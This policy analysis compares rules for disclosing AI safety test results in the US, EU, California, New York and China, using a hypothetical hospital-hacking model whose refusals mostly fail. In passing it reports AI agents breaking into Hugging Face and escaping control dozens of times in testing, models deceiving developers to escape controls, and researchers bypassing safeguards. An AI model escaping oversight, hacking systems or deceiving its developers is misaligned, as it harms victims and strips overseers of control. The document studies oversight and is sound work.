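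The argument from urgency also weakened once the models were offline, and again once Anthropic had a fix. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick asking for the technical evaluations behind the order, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for the order and a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). They offered to hear the answers in a classified session, which would have allowed some outside checking without publishing anything. As late as September, *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, described the directive as unpublished and noted that the government had disclosed no specific national-security finding.

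If the finding was trivial, security teams lost a useful tool for two and a half weeks for no good reason, and Anthropic's new filter still blocks more of programmers' harmless requests than the old one did. If it was serious, secrecy has weakened the government's case, because the only detailed public accounts come from the company it acted against and an expert who thinks the order was a mistake.

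## The EU AI Office: full reports to the regulator, summaries to the public

In the Fable 5 case, American officials acted on an adverse finding without giving the developer a written account of it. Under EU law, the developer writes the account and sends it to a regulator, the AI Office. The AI Office can see nearly all of a developer's results this way, though sometimes only after the model is on sale, and the public gets at most a summary.

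### From the first test to the Model Report

Suppose the model that can break into hospital networks is due for release in Europe on March 1, 2027. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer to evaluate it but sets no deadline for reporting the results. It is also unclear whether the Act gives the AI Office any right to see them before release, because the definition of a general-purpose AI model quoted on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

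The deadlines are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the Act's duties on systemic risk, which the experts who led the drafting expected to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026).

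If the hospital model's developer has signed, the results reach their readers as follows.

| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Framework: how the developer assesses and limits risks in general | AI Office, without redactions | By February 22 |
| Model Report: results, methods, sample transcripts, safeguards | AI Office | By March 1, or by March 22 with an extension |
| Interim report: why the developer considers the risks acceptable | AI Office | Without delay, if the full report is late |
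| Documentation of abilities and limits | Companies that build products on the model | No fixed date |
| Summary of the Model Report | The public | No fixed date, and only in some cases |
| Results of the Commission's own evaluation | AI Office and its experts | Probably after release |

The extension matters most when the findings are bad. A developer can send the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Its interim report must justify the release and explain how the company decided on it, but the scores, transcripts and outside evaluators' reports can wait. The regulator might learn on March 22 that the model's refusals failed in 18 of 20 attempts, three weeks after attackers got access to the model. Because the extension depends on the developer's good faith and not on how dangerous the model is, even a worrying open-weight model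 could qualify.

The developer also does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. Under the code, the developer must judge the risks acceptable before release. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

### What the AI Office reads

The Model Report must contain every evaluation result that helps explain the model's systemic risks, along with the tasks, scoring and methods testers used to bring out the model's abilities. The developer must compare the risks with and without its safeguards and describe the safeguards' limitations. It must also supply the standing instructions it gives the model, a broad description of the architecture and training data, and an outline of its plans for the next six months.

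The European Commission's code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The joint US–UK reports of 2024 did not include such samples. Random selection makes it harder for a developer to show the regulator only good behaviour, but five samples can miss misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in 10% of attempts, five samples have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one case, and 30 samples have about a 96% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The developer must also include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but it decides which transcripts meet that standard.

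Signatories must normally arrange tests by independent outside evaluators as well. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than an older one that counts as safe, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The code suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass those tests.

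The evaluators' reports go into the Model Report, but the evaluators still decide whether to publish their findings, subject to any confidentiality terms they have accepted. An outside evaluator could therefore be the first to tell the public about an adverse finding.

The developer may redact the Model Report only where a national security law binding the developer requires it. This exception could be important for American companies. If US agencies find in a classified test that a model can hack into hospital computers, American law may stop the developer from sharing the result with the AI Office, which would then have to rely on the developer's own tests or run new ones.

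Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a stronger model is about to replace the old one. They must also report serious incidents. If an attacker used the hospital model to cause serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, the developer would have to tell the AI Office within two days of learning that its model was involved.

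### When the public gets a summary

Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must describe, in broad terms, the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

These conditions leave the developer a great deal of discretion. The rule sets no deadline, and the developer makes the first judgement on whether publication is necessary. It doesn't have to mark what it has removed or explain why. The developer of the hospital model could write that it had found a cyber risk and reduced it to an acceptable level, but omit the 18 failures on the grounds that they might encourage attackers. Charnock and colleagues' rule that a developer may never redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable would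 close part of this gap.

Developers need not publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk, and must have no known differences likely to make it materially more dangerous. The reference model must either have gone on sale before the code came out in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment. The exemption is reasonable for a small variant of an old model, but customers may not know that a developer has used it or which older model was the reference.

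The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out that developers give their evaluation results to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Companies that build on a model must receive enough information to understand its abilities and limits, subject to trade secret protections. The only document the Act itself requires developers to publish is a summary of the training data. A software supplier may therefore know more about the hospital model's weaknesses than the hospital that buys its product.

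Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish documents about the tests and safeguards of their major models, usually called system cards or model cards. OpenAI published one for o1 in 2024, before the code existed, so the code is not the only reason companies publish them. These cards can be much more detailed than the code requires, but outsiders cannot compare them with the confidential Model Reports to see what the developer left out. The 2025 transparency index also found that voluntary publication has been patchy.

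Meta is the best-known company that has not signed the code. It must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission by other adequate means that it does. According to Christoph, the Commission has told companies that haven't signed to expect more requests for information and to answer in more detail. The AI Office could end up knowing as much about Meta's models as about any other company's, but Meta has not promised the public a summary.

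Developers have more time to bring older models into line with the Act. The deadline is August 2, 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

### When the Commission tests a model itself

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they don't show whether a developer complies, evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, especially after an alert from its scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The panel has 60 independent members, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports. Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.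 Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that it must also tell the Board what measures it takes after an alert.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including the model's trained parameters, its source code and the computers it runs on. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers do. This protects private tests better than the voluntary arrangements of 2024 appear to have done.

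The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must check whether they share owners or staff with any developer, or have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object if it doubts an expert's independence. The experts must keep sensitive information confidential. They have no stated right to decide whether to publish their findings, unlike the evaluators a developer hires under the code.

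A developer that refuses access can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph gives the maximum for this offence as 1%, but ComplianceHub correctly puts it at 3%, the same as for other breaches. Because the AI Office can impose these fines, it depends much less on developers' goodwill than CAISI or UK AISI does.

Most of these evaluations will probably take place after release, because the Act excludes models still in development. But the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the developer appears to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. The wording seems broad enough to cover a planned release as well as a model already on sale, although a developer could challenge its use against an unreleased model. EU treaties require the Commission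 to state reasons for its decisions, so the developer would at least learn what it had supposedly done wrong. Anthropic could not learn this from the Commerce Department's letter.

### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 requires the AI Office and its experts to respect the confidentiality of everything they obtain, in particular to protect five interests. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* reproduces the list.

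The first is intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret (Margoni and King, 2026, *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*). The training method behind the hospital model could easily meet all three conditions.

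The 18 failures in 20 attempts are a harder case. The developer would lose customers if the failures became known, so in one sense the secrecy is worth money. The preamble to the EU's Trade Secrets Directive treats likely harm to a company's business interests as a sign of commercial value. But by that reasoning any hidden product defect would be a trade secret, and the rule is supposed to protect useful knowledge. Developers could also use the vaguer phrase "confidential business information". Margoni and King argue that it should mean the same as "trade secret", since companies could otherwise apply it to almost anything.

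Even a real trade secret loses this protection in the cases listed in Article 5 of the directive. These cover press freedom, people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, workers who inform their representatives, and other legitimate interests that the law recognises. An engineer who exposed a falsified Model Report might rely on the exception for revealing wrongdoing.

Article 78 also protects enforcement of the Act, particularly inspections, investigations and audits. This would justify keeping a test secret for as long as the AI Office uses it, or waiting to announce a suspicion until investigators have examined the model. This reason for withholding a result weakens once the investigation is over.

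The public and national security ground best fits hazardous detail. It would cover the flaw in the remote-access program and the wording that defeats the model's refusals. The last two grounds cover criminal or administrative proceedings, such as a case that may end in a fine, and classified information, such as an intelligence report from a member state.

The list does not include embarrassment, but the words "in particular" mean that the list is not complete, so a cautious official could still treat everything in a Model Report as confidential.

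The confidentiality duty does not affect the authorities' power to exchange information or issue warnings. The AI Office could therefore warn hospitals about the model, though Article 78 does not define a warning or require one. It can also share confidential information with a foreign regulator where necessary, if an agreement between them guarantees adequate confidentiality. UK AISI may not qualify, because it tests models but does not regulate them.

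The authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it. Signatories of the code keep documentation for at least ten years after release. Someone investigating a model's failure years later may therefore find that only the developer still has the evidence.

Article 78 has applied since August 2, 2025, so its duty already covered any Model Reports that developers sent in the year before enforcement began. Article 113 lists it among the provisions that apply from that date, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* page incorrectly gives August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date.

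### Who can read the file when a case begins

Before fining a developer, the Commission sends it preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, up from 14 in the draft that CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) describes. The developer can ask to see the Commission's file only at this stage, and the European Commission's regulation gives nobody else access.

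The developer receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted documents on file, but they must not share the contents with it. Neither the developer nor these advisers can read the internal papers of the Commission, the Board and the scientific panel. This shows that the EU can let critics examine sensitive evidence without publishing it, although the only critics given access here are those the developer has hired.

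The regulation also has a sensible procedure for testing claims of secrecy. The Commission can require a company to justify its claim for each document or passage, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what it removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose information over the company's objection, after at least a week's notice, if it finds that the information is not secret or that an overriding interest favours disclosure.

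This procedure applies to information obtained for formal proceedings that may lead to a fine. It does not cover Model Reports that developers file routinely, so most confidentiality claims may never receive the same scrutiny.

No article of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish its evaluation results or decisions. Companies may have to identify the secrets in a decision, which suggests that the drafters expected some publication, but the Commission chooses whether to publish. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires the Commission to publish the main content of its decisions against large platforms, including any penalties. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* notes that the AI Act does require a public list of models with systemic risk. The list identifies which models have extra duties but does not show how they performed.

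### Asking for a Model Report

Under Regulation 1049/2001, any EU citizen or resident, and any organisation based in the EU, can still request a document that the Commission holds, even if a company wrote it. The requester does not have to give a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. If it refuses, the requester can ask it to reconsider, then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

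The Commission would normally consult the developer first. It must refuse if disclosure would harm public security, however strong the public interest in the document. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest. For the hospital model, the flaw would stay secret, and the dispute would be over whether to release the verdict and scores.

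Two rulings on drug tests show how specific a developer's objections would have to be. In the first case, PTC Therapeutics had sent the European Medicines Agency a clinical study report on Translarna, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease. When another company requested the report, the agency decided to release it with some passages redacted. In the second case, MSD Animal Health and Intervet objected to the release of toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs. The companies argued that the law should presume such reports confidential as a whole.

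The Court of Justice ruled against the companies in both cases on January 22, 2020. It held that an institution may rely on a general presumption of confidentiality but does not have to. A company that objects must explain how releasing particular passages would harm its commercial interests, and the harm must be reasonably foreseeable, not purely hypothetical. An AI developer that objected to releasing its Model Report would therefore have to explain how a competitor could use a specific result, such as a score of 18 out of 20, rather than just mark the report confidential.

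The rulings are of limited use to requesters because in both cases the agency wanted to release the documents. If the Commission would rather refuse a request, it can try to invoke the presumption itself. EU courts have accepted such a presumption for the Commission's files in cartel and merger cases, partly because the law already restricts access to those files. The implementing regulation similarly restricts access to AI files, so the Commission would have a good argument once it had opened proceedings. Its argument would be weaker for a routine Model Report, which more closely resembles the drug companies' filings.

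Courts also expect a requester to show a specific public interest, and a general appeal to transparency is seldom enough. This requirement worked against Patrick Breyer, a German politician who sought documents on iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project on automated lie detection at borders. The General Court ordered a partial reconsideration in 2021 but otherwise largely accepted the refusal to release the documents, and the Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in 2023. A hospital already using a model with failing safeguards would have a more concrete interest than Breyer had, but it would first need to suspect the failure.

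Even a well-founded request may succeed too late to be useful. The PTC ruling came more than four years after the agency decided to release the report. Drugs stay in use for decades, but most AI models would be obsolete after four years.

### Too much secrecy, or the price of candour?

The lawyer Ian Gauci argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that Article 78 lets developers use trade secrets to obstruct regulators. He wants companies to have to prove, within strict time limits, that disclosure would cause specific harm. But he attributes a line about not hindering enforcement to Article 78 that isn't there, and he treats "strictly necessary" as a limit on disclosure, when it limits what the authorities may request. The implementing regulation also addresses much of his complaint, since the Commission can now demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses.

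Critics make a stronger case about the public's access than about the regulator's. Margoni and King warn that without independent review, developers will in effect certify their own secrecy claims. They would require the developer to prove its claim and an authority to decide, recording reasons that a court could examine. They draw on a 2025 case in which the Court of Justice held that the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse to explain an automated decision simply by invoking trade secrets. That case rested on a customer's right to information about their own data, so it supports public access to Model Reports only by analogy.

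The AI Office could also use outside help in reading the reports. Christoph describes the office's unit for the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation to expand the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. If a small team misreads a result, no outsider can notice the mistake.

The European Commission's *Recital 167* justifies the Act's secrecy on the grounds that it supports "trustful and constructive cooperation" among the authorities. The same reasoning applies to developers. The Model Report covers things that a company would hate to publish, such as the limitations of its safeguards and the conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. If rivals and lawyers could read the report, companies would probably write it as blandly as possible. Fines are a poor remedy because the AI Office can punish only the omissions it discovers. Companies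 might also leave the code or delay releasing their models in Europe.

This is a good argument for keeping the full Model Report confidential, but a much weaker one for withholding the AI Office's own conclusions. A developer that expected a bad public verdict might still slant its report, but it would risk a fine and an evaluation in which the Commission's experts had the same access as the developer's own staff. Drug companies kept filing detailed studies in Europe after learning that the regulator might release them, although they had less choice because they cannot sell a drug without approval.

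Under current law, the AI Office could publish a short verdict on the hospital model by leaving out trade secrets and hazardous detail and using its power to issue warnings. But nothing in Article 78, the implementing regulation or the code requires it to do so. A hospital that hears nothing cannot tell whether the AI Office found the model safe, found it dangerous or never tested it.

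## California and New York: developers publish, with redactions

California's law requires developers to publish a summary of their own test results by the day they release a model, and no state official reads or approves it first. This is almost the opposite of the EU's approach, under which the regulator sees nearly everything, though the public may see nothing.

### What developers publish by release day

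California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to large developers of these models, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, how it judges its safeguards before a release, and how it uses outside testers. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

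The developer must publish the test results in a separate transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card that contains this information is enough. This timing is better for customers than that of the American and British institutes, which published their 2024 reports only after the models went on sale.

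The duty covers only "catastrophic" risks, meaning foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A hacking risk counts only if the model would carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight. If the hospital model mostly helps a human hacker, its developer could argue that the finding doesn't belong in the report.

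The developer also only has to summarise the assessments it made under its own framework. It must disclose how far outsiders were involved, but it does not have to say what they concluded. A developer might satisfy the law by writing "Two outside organisations tested the model's cyber abilities", even if both thought the safeguards were inadequate.

A developer that abandons a release does not have to publish a report, so the public may never learn of findings serious enough to stop a release. The law also does not require a new report when someone discovers a problem after release. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, and SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish that finding. Anthropic later added a stronger filter, which might have counted as a substantial modification, but the law does not define the term.

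### What only the state receives

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

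These reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, as are reports from employees who warn the state about a danger. The legislature's stated reason is that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company could plausibly have argued that it had nothing to report under SB 53.

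### How the redaction rule works

If the developer of the hospital model wants to remove a passage from its draft transparency report, the statute requires the removal to be necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with a federal or state law. Unlike the list in the EU's Article 78, this list is exhaustive, and it doesn't include embarrassment or lost sales. The flaw in the remote-access program easily qualifies on public safety grounds. The result of 18 failed refusals in 20 attempts is much more doubtful, although the developer might claim that publishing it would attract attackers.

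The published version must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". For the hospital model, an adequate note might read: "We have removed the name of a program and an account of a flaw in it, because its users have not yet installed a fix." Readers would learn that the flaw exists and that they could reasonably ask for the details once users have installed the fix. If even that description would be dangerous, the developer can be vaguer.

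The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, half as long as signatories of the EU code must keep their documentation. It doesn't have to give the state a copy. If the Attorney General suspects that a redaction is improper, the remedy is to sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which nobody else can do. A fine of 3% of turnover under the EU's rules would be $15 million for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for counting as large.

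A bigger weakness of the rule is that SB 53 requires only summaries of the results. A developer that writes "testing identified some weaknesses in the model's safeguards" has left out the 18 failures without redacting anything, so it has no redaction to justify and arguably no full text to keep. The rule therefore works better on documents that developers must publish in full, such as the framework, than on test results.

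A separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk puts some limit on what developers can say. A developer that wrote "we have fixed the weaknesses" would break the law if the model's refusals still failed on release day. Writing "we have fixed some weaknesses" probably would not, particularly since the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

### New York's version

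New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now very similar to California's SB 53. Lawmakers replaced much of the original text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026. The table compares SB 53 with the amended act, as written in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

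| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Release-day report | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | The same |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with law | The same |
| Duty to describe and justify redactions | Yes | Yes |
| How long the developer keeps the full text | Five years | Five years |
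| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Public-records access to incident reports | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Regulator's power to add publication duties | None in the act | Yes |

The last row could prove the most important. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Without new legislation, the office could conceivably require developers to publish scores instead of a loose summary. California would need another bill to do this.

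New York also exempts the confidential summaries on internal use from its public-records law, but the exemption cites the wrong section. It refers to reports under section 1421, while the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A requester might try to exploit the error, although the legislature's intention is clear enough.

### Whether federal action has displaced these laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that it directs federal agencies to challenge laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order does not repeal state statutes. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress, and neither appears to have overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In October 2026, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed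 both among enacted state laws, along with one in Illinois, and in November the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published advice on putting SB 53 into practice.

SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can give the government early access to a model on terms that include nondisclosure. If those terms form a contract and forbid a developer to reveal that federal agencies tested its model, or what they found, SB 53 might not require the developer to mention the tests. Outsiders cannot judge how likely this is because the administration has kept the framework for early access secret. The amended RAISE Act has no such clause, though it permits redactions that federal law requires.

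### Two disclosures from 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In the safety report, OpenAI disclosed that it was treating the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity, an adverse rating it had not given to any earlier release. It also treated the model as High in biology, but not in the ability to improve AI systems.

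The High cyber rating was a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold but could not rule it out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the rating in a post. Fortune (2026) quoted the post and listed the company's countermeasures, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced abilities.

This is a point in favour of letting developers publish, though SB 53 may not be the cause. In Brookings' view, much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do.

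The rating also let outsiders check whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving their developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had added these before the release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. According to Fortune's fuller account (2026), OpenAI had said in its report on GPT-5.3-Codex that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

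The Midas Project could make this complaint without inside access by comparing a public rule with a public rating. Outsiders can't do this with the confidential reports that developers file in Europe. But OpenAI wrote both of the public documents, and it used the one with the rating to explain what the rule meant. A developer's duty to follow its own framework is weak if the developer can settle the framework's ambiguities in its own favour on release day.

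The dispute resumed after the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted OpenAI had properly set up its safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. The public was even less able to check this, because under SB 53 developers send assessments of internal use to the state in confidence.

Anthropic's disclosure about Claude Mythos Preview in April is a better example of how to withhold information. SB 53 probably applied to that model even though Anthropic never put it on general sale, because the law treats providing a model to other companies for their use as deployment. Anthropic said it was withholding descriptions of software flaws because the flaws were unpatched, which is roughly the explanation the redaction rule requires.

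Anthropic went further than the law requires by publishing hashes, which guard against later rewriting. Under SB 53, a developer can keep the full text in its own files for five years and then delete it, and the public cannot check it in the meantime. Adding a hash to each redaction would take almost no effort.

### Who checks the developer's account

The Carnegie report, by Singer and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify what they claim. The report recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also says that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be.

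This advice is sensible, but it suggests that much of the system for verification has yet to be built. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves do not discredit the report, but they are a reason to look for a harsher assessment as well.

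ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute's text supports this view. It protects employees who take concerns to the authorities, but it gives no official the power to test a model or inspect a developer's files routinely.

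An earlier draft of California's law would have required annual third-party audits from 2030 to check whether developers were following their own protocols, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The final law has no such requirement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

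California has since adopted what the governor's office calls the country's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. They will take time to have any effect, because the state's register of auditors doesn't have to be fully running until January 1, 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*).

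The Attorney General is the strongest check for now, but even that office has struggled to get information. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, even though it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

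No court has ruled on any of this yet. Although SB 53 also forbids misleading statements and breaches of a published framework, the complaint's title page cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state may have preferred those laws because SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million and defines incidents narrowly.

### The developers' reply

The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying it is working on the problem and that California is targeting a difficulty faced by "every major AI lab". If other labs do face the same difficulty, that is an argument for wider disclosure, since customers would want to know how often those labs' agents escape too. In August, OpenAI, which writes these reports itself, had argued that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

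A better argument for letting developers publish is that they know the models. They understand their own tests, can tell which details would help a competitor or an attacker, and can publish on release day without waiting for a regulator. A government editor might be slower and more cautious, as CAISI's long silence suggests. AEI also considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

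These are good reasons to let the developer write the first draft and propose the redactions, but not to let it decide alone how to word a bad result. A developer about to launch an expensive product has a strong incentive to write "some weaknesses" instead of "18 failures in 20 attempts", much as a drug company does when a regulator rejects its drug. OpenAI was candid about GPT-5.3-Codex, but customers can also take a high cyber rating as a sign that the model is very good at programming. A failed safeguard doesn't help sell the model, and it is the finding a developer is most likely to play down in a summary.

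Developers could fix much of this without exposing trade secrets by publishing the main scores for any test that counted against release, along with a short statement from the outside evaluator that the developers could not edit. New York's new office could propose both under its rule-making power once the RAISE Act takes effect in January.

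## China: required tests whose outcomes appear only as a list of approved services

Unlike California and New York, China tests generative AI services before they open to the public. Regulators can refuse to let a service open. They publish the names of the services that pass and privately notify the developers of those that fail.

### Who must file, and who sees the results

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them with six other bodies. Article 17 requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator, as Xie and Zhao (2023) explain in *Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security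 Assessment Requirements*. The wording seems broad enough to cover most public chatbots. A company whose app simply calls a model that someone else has filed need only register the app with a local office.

Regulators can reject an application for filing. Guangzhou's *Guide to Algorithm Filing and Large-Model Filing and Registration* sets out the steps. The developer first tests its own model. It then sends the provincial internet office its assessment report, test questions and list of blocked keywords, along with test accounts both with and without the service's added filters. The accounts without filters let officials see how the model behaves on its own.

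The provincial office checks the documents and runs its own safety test. If the service fails, the office tells the developer what to change, and the developer can try again. If it passes, the national regulator reviews it again and either issues a filing number or requires the developer to repeat the filing. The guide doesn't provide for anyone else to see the results.

### The questions and the pass marks

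The pass marks are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. It follows TC260-003, a technical document from early 2024 that, according to the European standards project SESEC, set a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. The newer standard is recommended, not mandatory, as the "T" in its number indicates. But its drafters wrote it to support filing and testing, so a developer that wants a filing number has good reason to meet it.

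The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as the standard is titled, lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "socialist core values", from incitement to overthrow the socialist system to the promotion of terrorism or pornography
- discrimination
- commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property
- violations of other people's rights, such as privacy
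- inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive uses, such as medicine

The developer's main question bank must hold at least 2,000 questions and cover all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups and 20 on each of the others. The developer must also keep a bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse and another of at least 500 it should answer. The latter includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model cannot pass by refusing every sensitive subject. The developer must update all three banks at least once a month.

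The table shows the smallest samples that the standard allows, with invented results for a model that narrowly fails.

| Check | Sample | Pass mark | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% | 912 (91.2%) |
| The same, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 90% | 905 (90.5%) |
| Refuses questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% | 284 (94.7%) |
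| Refuses questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% | 12 (4%) |

The model made 284 correct refusals, one short of the 285 required. Missing that one pass mark makes the result for the whole group of output checks "non-compliant", regardless of the other scores. An official might conceivably be lenient, because the 90% mark is in the standard's main requirements while the refusal marks are only in an appendix of reference methods. If not, the developer would adjust the model and resubmit it. If it then passed, it would get the same kind of filing number as a model that had refused all 300.

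Luck can decide whether a model near the pass mark passes. A model that would refuse 94% of all such questions should fail, but it has about a 28% chance of passing on a random sample of 300. If its developer submitted it three times without improving it, and testers drew new questions each time, it would have a more than 60% chance of passing this check at least once. Publishing the number of attempts would let readers account for this.

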